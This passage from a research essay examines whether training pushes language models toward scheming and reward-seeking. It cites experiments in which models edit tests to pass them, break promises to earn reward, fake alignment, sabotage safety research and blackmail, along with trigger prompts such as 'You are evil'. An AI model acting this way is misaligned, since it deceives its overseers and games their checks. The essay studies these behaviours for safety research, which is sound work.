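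Carlsmith notes that simplicity might also matter through its effect on reward, because a simple goal could free up weights that the model can use to earn more reward. Speed can affect reward too, and Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal. Both effects may be larger early in training, when a weak model has less capacity to spare.

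### The claim that longer-term goals cost reward

David Wheaton puts the chance of scheming in the first transformative AI systems below 1 percent by default, and he bases much of his case on what a single update would do to a situationally aware model with a misaligned, short-term goal. He argues that making the goal very slightly longer-term would not make scheming worthwhile, but would give the model a reason to sacrifice some reward now for something it wants later. Gradient descent should therefore push the goal back toward the short term.

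In the gold-coin calculation, an agent with γ = 0.9 might spend part of an episode preparing to collect coins in the next one. Its reward would then fall as γ rose from zero, and would rise only near the threshold of 0.986. If so, training would push an agent that starts with a short horizon away from the threshold, which is an even bigger obstacle than a gradient of zero.

An exchange between Wheaton and Christiano includes both kinds of claim. Wheaton asked why a model would develop long-term goals in pretraining. Christiano answered that such goals lead to good performance, because a model with them would scheme. Wheaton replied that an infinitesimal step toward longer-term goals would not bring that benefit. Both could be right, because Christiano's answer is about the reward a finished schemer gets, while Wheaton's reply is about the next gradient update.

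Wheaton's argument has the same gap as Hubinger's path analysis because it depends on the push away from long-term goals persisting. Developers increasingly want agents that can carry out long projects, and rewarding such work could lengthen a model's horizon for reasons unrelated to scheming. If this raised γ above 0.986, the same kind of update would begin to favor scheming. The push also exists only if long-term goals reduce the model's reward during training. An agent that cannot affect later episodes will behave the same whether or not it cares about them, so its reward does not push its horizon in either direction.

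Wheaton expects developers to start with shorter tasks and eventually train for long-term goals, and argues that the model's goals will already be aligned when that later training begins. A pretrained model already has good concepts of following instructions and behaving ethically, so fine-tuning only has to connect its goals to them. A model that aims to do what it best understands the developers to want has no separate goal to hide, even if its understanding is flawed. When it makes mistakes, training then improves that understanding.

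This reverses the order in Hubinger's path analysis, where the model has misaligned proxies before it understands the objective. Wheaton's order seems more plausible for language models, which learn a lot about human wishes before reinforcement learning begins. But it too describes an early stage, and later training on long tasks could still weaken the connection. The argument gives good reason to expect that training an instruction-following model on short tasks will do little to push it toward scheming, but the estimate of less than 1 percent also depends on this holding through everything developers do afterward.

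### The claim that unused machinery withers

Another argument is that training will remove the machinery for scheming, such as circuits for detecting a chance to escape, even if a model has it at some point. A schemer that behaves perfectly during training never uses those circuits to escape, so they don't increase its reward, while regularization keeps shrinking them.

The most common regularizer of this kind is *weight decay*, which multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 at each update. If s is the strength of a circuit, λ the strength of the decay and g(s) the push from reward, then

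ds/dt = g(s) − λs

where t is again the learning rate times the number of updates. If the circuit is completely unused, g is zero and s shrinks exponentially. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, it loses half its strength in about 23,000 updates. With a learning rate of 0.000001, that takes about 7 million updates, so a reinforcement learning run of a few thousand would hardly affect it.

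A schemer's circuits may also be in use during training. Its good performance comes from the reasoning "I should behave well for now", so reward maintains that reasoning. The circuits for planning and for judging what others know are also useful in ordinary tasks. If reward supports a circuit even slightly, the circuit can settle at the strength where g(s) = λs instead of disappearing. Only the parts useful solely for a future escape should disappear, and those might be very small.

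Carlsmith considers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on disuse. A schemer spends effort on reasoning that a reward-seeker doesn't need, so training might gradually turn it into a reward-seeker. But training might also turn a reward-seeker into a schemer if it strongly favors simpler goals. The result depends on which pressure is stronger and whether it lasts, and neither can be inferred from a single update that makes scheming slightly weaker.

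Hubinger's claim about crystallized goals requires regularization to be too slow to change a schemer's goals, in which case it is probably also too slow to remove the schemer's unused circuits. Deliberately penalizing scheming might not help. Hubinger expects that if developers trick a schemer into revealing itself and train against what they saw, the smallest change will be to make it more cautious about when to act. This is another direction claim, and it could be false for a model whose scheming depends on a few easily weakened circuits.

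In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger cited Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiments as evidence against withering. The researchers had trained hidden misbehavior into models, and further training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. A critic replied that this said very little about scheming that arises naturally, because the researchers had put the behavior there on purpose. Hubinger agreed that the results were not definitive. The results count against the claim that further training always removes such machinery, but they don't show how long it would last if it arose naturally.

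## Measurements from training runs of language models

A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believe the grader rewards. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on that belief. Their definition is broader than Turner's because it includes a model that seeks approval only as a means to another goal, as a schemer would.

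### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues used *synthetic document finetuning*, which continues a model's training on invented articles, memos and papers that treat some claim as true. Afterward, the model tends to act as if it believed the claim. They trained two copies of each model this way. One copy's documents reported that an automated grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never showed an AI system acting on either preference, so the copies had no example to imitate.

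Both copies then wrote code for the same tasks. If the first used comprehensions at rate p₁ and the second at rate p₂, the measurement is the gap in log-odds:

log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader against users.

The documents describe two parties because an earlier version with only one failed. Models that learned one party's preference assumed that others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law requires comprehensions and concluded that the leadership wanted them too. Similarly, a model that learned only about the grader might write comprehensions to please users.

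To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gaps usually pointed to the party each version was trained to please. But on three of the four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to favor the grader slightly. Its gap had still moved toward users compared with the original model's, so changes in the gap are more trustworthy than its sign.

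### A trend across one run of o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so these checkpoints differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, using three features of coding style and 14 sets of tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favor rose from the early to the late checkpoint against each of the other three. The gap changed much less when the documents gave conflicting preferences to two of those three, so the model had not just become more responsive to preferences in general.

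Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by using the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
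|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early one's on what it believed the grader rewarded. When the grader supposedly rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one, so someone who measured only that condition would have concluded that training made the model more honest. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

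The trend varied between sets of tasks. For short Python problems and the promise-breaking tasks, the probability that the gap between the grader and each rival had grown was at least 99 percent. For coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader had gained relative to users was only 17 percent, so it had probably fallen relative to them. For ordinary programming exercises, the probabilities ranged from 60 to 81 percent. In the ten remaining sets, the probability exceeded 95 percent in 20 of the 30 comparisons with the grader.

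Part of the rise may reflect memory of the documents' claims, which the late checkpoint mentioned in its reasoning more often than the early one did. When the researchers counted only attempts that recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew. But this check is weak, because on each of the ten remaining sets it kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's attempts.

These results show that the updates between the early and late checkpoints raised this φ in total, and therefore on average. They don't show which updates raised it, or whether the next update would.

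### What the trend suggests about longer runs and later models

Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost any environment. The trend supports this for the part of the run they measured. It would continue in a longer run only if training kept reinforcing reward-seeking, which depends on whether the model still meets tasks where following the grader gets more reward than following the developers' intentions.

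The difference between the two copies on the honesty test is already 78 points and cannot exceed 100, so it has little room to rise further. A longer run could matter more by spreading the tendency to tasks where it was weak, such as the coding tasks with ethical dilemmas, but we can't infer from the existing trend whether it would.

Predictions about later models need further assumptions, because those models start from different weights and usually go through safety training. That training could reduce reward-seeking, or it could merely teach a model that graders reward honesty in certain situations. In the second case, the model would behave well in those situations because it still seeks reward.

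Højmark and colleagues cite evidence consistent with the o3 trend from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5. The model's unwritten reasoning about graders grew during training, and its training reward fell when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader. The fall in reward is close to evidence about direction. If slightly weakening the representation lowers reward, then slightly strengthening it should raise reward, and the reward gradient has a component toward strengthening it. But a large intervention could lower reward for other reasons, such as by disrupting the model generally.

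### After training that rewards exploits

Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the model could pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues tested this version and the original on short Python problems. Averaged over the three rivals, the two copies differed in how often they used comprehensions by 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the version that had learned to exploit tests. The same comparison for another model, Kimi K2.5, gave 2 and 15 points.

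This is a comparison of outcomes. The documents never mentioned test-editing, so a narrow habit of editing tests can't easily explain why the models became more responsive to a grader's preferences in coding style. The result supports the view that rewarding exploits can strengthen a more general tendency, but the size of the effect differed greatly between the two models. The method may have underestimated the effect in Kimi K2.5, because the documents were about OpenAI's grader, which may be less relevant to that model.

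### How learning to exploit tests can spread

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behavior produces other kinds in unrelated situations. In the original example, models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revisits this example.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid's team trained models in coding environments with exploitable tests. The models learned the exploits, but also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. The team then used *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction during training that presents the unwanted behavior as acceptable. The models still learned to exploit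 the tests, but their misbehavior no longer extended beyond the exploits.

MacDiarmid compared outcomes, but Jose and Stastny also followed the change during training. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, along with hints on how to exploit the tests. Their misalignment score combined several evaluations, including chances to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. The score rose as the model learned to exploit the coding tests, and stayed low in runs where the model never did. With an inoculation prompt, models that exploited the tests scored about as low as models that had never learned to.

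Their experiments also show why extrapolating a trend is risky. In one set of runs, the misalignment score stopped rising once the model exploited the tests in nearly every attempt. By then almost all attempts earned the same reward, so the updates had nearly stopped.

### Why the reward does not determine what an update teaches

An instruction in the prompt can change the result of training even when the attempts and their rewards are the same. This is because the reward in a policy-gradient update only scales ∇log π_θ(y | x), which depends on the current weights, the attempt y and the prompt x, including any instructions.

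Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest in *The Persona Selection Model* how the prompt could matter. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and on their account, training on a response strengthens the kinds that would have given that response to that prompt.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a model acts as a conscientious character with probability 0.99 and as a malicious one with probability 0.01, and each character has its own logit. The derivative of log π(y | x) with respect to a character's logit is

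P(character | y, x) − P(character | x)

The derivative is how much seeing the response raises the probability of the character. Suppose that when nobody asks for an exploit, the conscientious character exploits the tests 1 percent of the time and the malicious one 50 percent. An exploit then raises the probability of the malicious character from about 0.01 to about 0.34, so the derivative is about 0.33 and rewarding the exploit strengthens that character. Now suppose the prompt asks for exploits and both characters comply half the time. The exploit is no longer evidence of malice, and the derivative is zero. The update can still make both characters more likely to exploit tests, so the exploits continue.

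Real networks may not contain separate characters like these, but the example shows how the claim that rewarding exploits pushes the model toward malice could be true with one prompt and false with another.

The same principle applies to harmless traits. In a toy experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give playful, brief responses. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model became almost as playful as it did with neutral prompts, but hardly any briefer. Earlier training also made a difference in an Anthropic experiment, where models trained on the same examples of cheese preferences learned different values depending on which documents they had trained on beforehand.

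Jose and Stastny tried to protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 such documents, which presented exploiting tests as compatible with being aligned. The model then defended this view when questioned and in debate. But after reinforcement learning, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned exploits without the documents. The view it expressed therefore didn't predict how the updates would change it.

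This also raises a doubt about Højmark's method, which relies on similar documents to change beliefs. The doubt is limited because Højmark and colleagues measured behavior immediately after the documents, without further reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't depend on the new beliefs controlling how a model learns later.

### Misbehavior that appears only with certain prompts

The evidence for inoculation prompting is mixed. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit. Even when inoculation seems to work, some prompts can still bring out the misbehavior. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that inoculated models behaved well by default but easily misbehaved when given a system prompt such as "You are evil".

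Dubiński and colleagues found that less obvious prompts can have the same effect. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful conversations. Without a system prompt, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 25 percent. In models trained with inoculation prompting, even an instruction with the opposite meaning could trigger misbehavior if it resembled the one used in training.

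These are also measurements of outcomes, and they show that the result depends on the prompts used to measure φ. Most of the experiments trained models to imitate supplied answers. The effect was weaker but still present when the models learned from their own answers, as they do in reinforcement learning.

### Why a general solution may be easier to learn

A model trained to give bad career advice could learn to give bad advice only about careers, or it could become misaligned in general. Both solutions fit the training data. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) found that a general misaligned solution is easier to learn than a narrow one.

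Other measurements of outcomes are consistent with this. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in fields ranging from health to car maintenance, and each set of answers caused a similar amount of broad misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), more than 95 percent of answers from the smaller model OLMo 3 7B were aligned before such training, but more than 40 percent were misaligned afterward. Questions about safety and harm produced the most misalignment, but it also appeared in answers about everyday relationships.

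*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a more direct search for a narrow solution across 29 learning-rate schedules, using one model and one kind of training data. No schedule produced better general alignment with a similar or lower training loss. The general solution therefore did not depend on one particular schedule, although other changes to training could still produce a narrow one.

One possible reason is that pretraining has already built the general tendency. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions associated with traits had formed early in pretraining and could still steer the fully trained model.

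A small calculation shows how this could affect learning. Suppose the training data require a signal s to equal 1, and

s = 3g + n

where g is the strength of a general tendency and n that of a narrow one. The factor of 3 means that the network already has a strong connection from the general tendency to behavior. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero, changes g three times as fast as n and ends at g = 0.3 and n = 0.1. The general tendency then supplies 90 percent of the signal. A purely narrow solution, with g = 0 and n = 1, would fit the data just as well. The loss alone therefore supports no endpoint claim about g, but the direction of the updates predicts the outcome correctly.

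### Predicting a change from the training data

If researchers could calculate how a dataset will change a model, they could find problems before training. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, introduced one method. A *persona vector*, as Lambert explains, is the difference between a model's average internal activity on responses that show a trait and on responses that do not. To predict the effect of a dataset, researchers compare the activity on its responses with the activity on the responses the model would naturally give:

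predicted change = average of (h_data − h_natural) · v

Here h is the internal activity on a response and v is the persona vector. The calculation describes a direction at the starting weights, and researchers test it against the outcome of a whole training stage.

Chen and colleagues compared how different datasets affect the same trait, which requires some models already trained on known datasets. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) instead tried to predict which of 265 values a single dataset would strengthen most. An earlier paper from the same project, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* by Sun, Conmy and Engels, studied the DPO stage of Olmo 3 7B, where each example has a preferred and a rejected response. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, but most of the actual change came from the model refusing fewer requests. Many of the values are related to refusal,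 so the method may mainly have detected that one change.

In the later work, the correlations were usually positive but varied between datasets. For a dataset of buggy code, a method based on the model's internal activity predicted some of the loss of safety-related values, but a method that compared only the texts did not, presumably because the coding prompts looked harmless.

The method failed on a dataset meant to make a model less harmful. The preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that the model would become safer. The model became less safe, because even the preferred responses were much less safe than its own.

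A related experiment used 16,000 pairs of responses, and then the same pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. Swapping them reversed the calculated direction, but the actual effects differed in size. The swapped pairs pushed the model toward safety more than the original pairs pushed it away. The method ranks values only by how much they are likely to change relative to one another, so it can't predict whether a model will become dangerous.

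### Improving a test without improving the model

When a test reveals bad behavior, developers can train the model on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried this approach on Claude Sonnet 4. Their tests used fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, which reduced the average rate of misbehavior from 22 to 15 percent.

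Transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set reduced it to about 1 percent. The assistant refused to misbehave in all these datasets, so refusal alone doesn't explain why some worked much better than others. But training on dilemmas like those in the original test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. This training moved the model toward better behavior if φ is the rate on the original test, but not if φ is the rate on the audits.

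Another dataset contained conversations in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved results on the original test as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior among the models compared on an older version of the audit.

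Reinforcement learning can also produce broad improvement. OpenAI trained models to show beneficial traits in realistic conversations and found improvements in seemingly unrelated behavior. The models also became harder to push toward harmful behavior with hostile prompts or further training.

Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on artificial dilemmas like those in the tests, had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.
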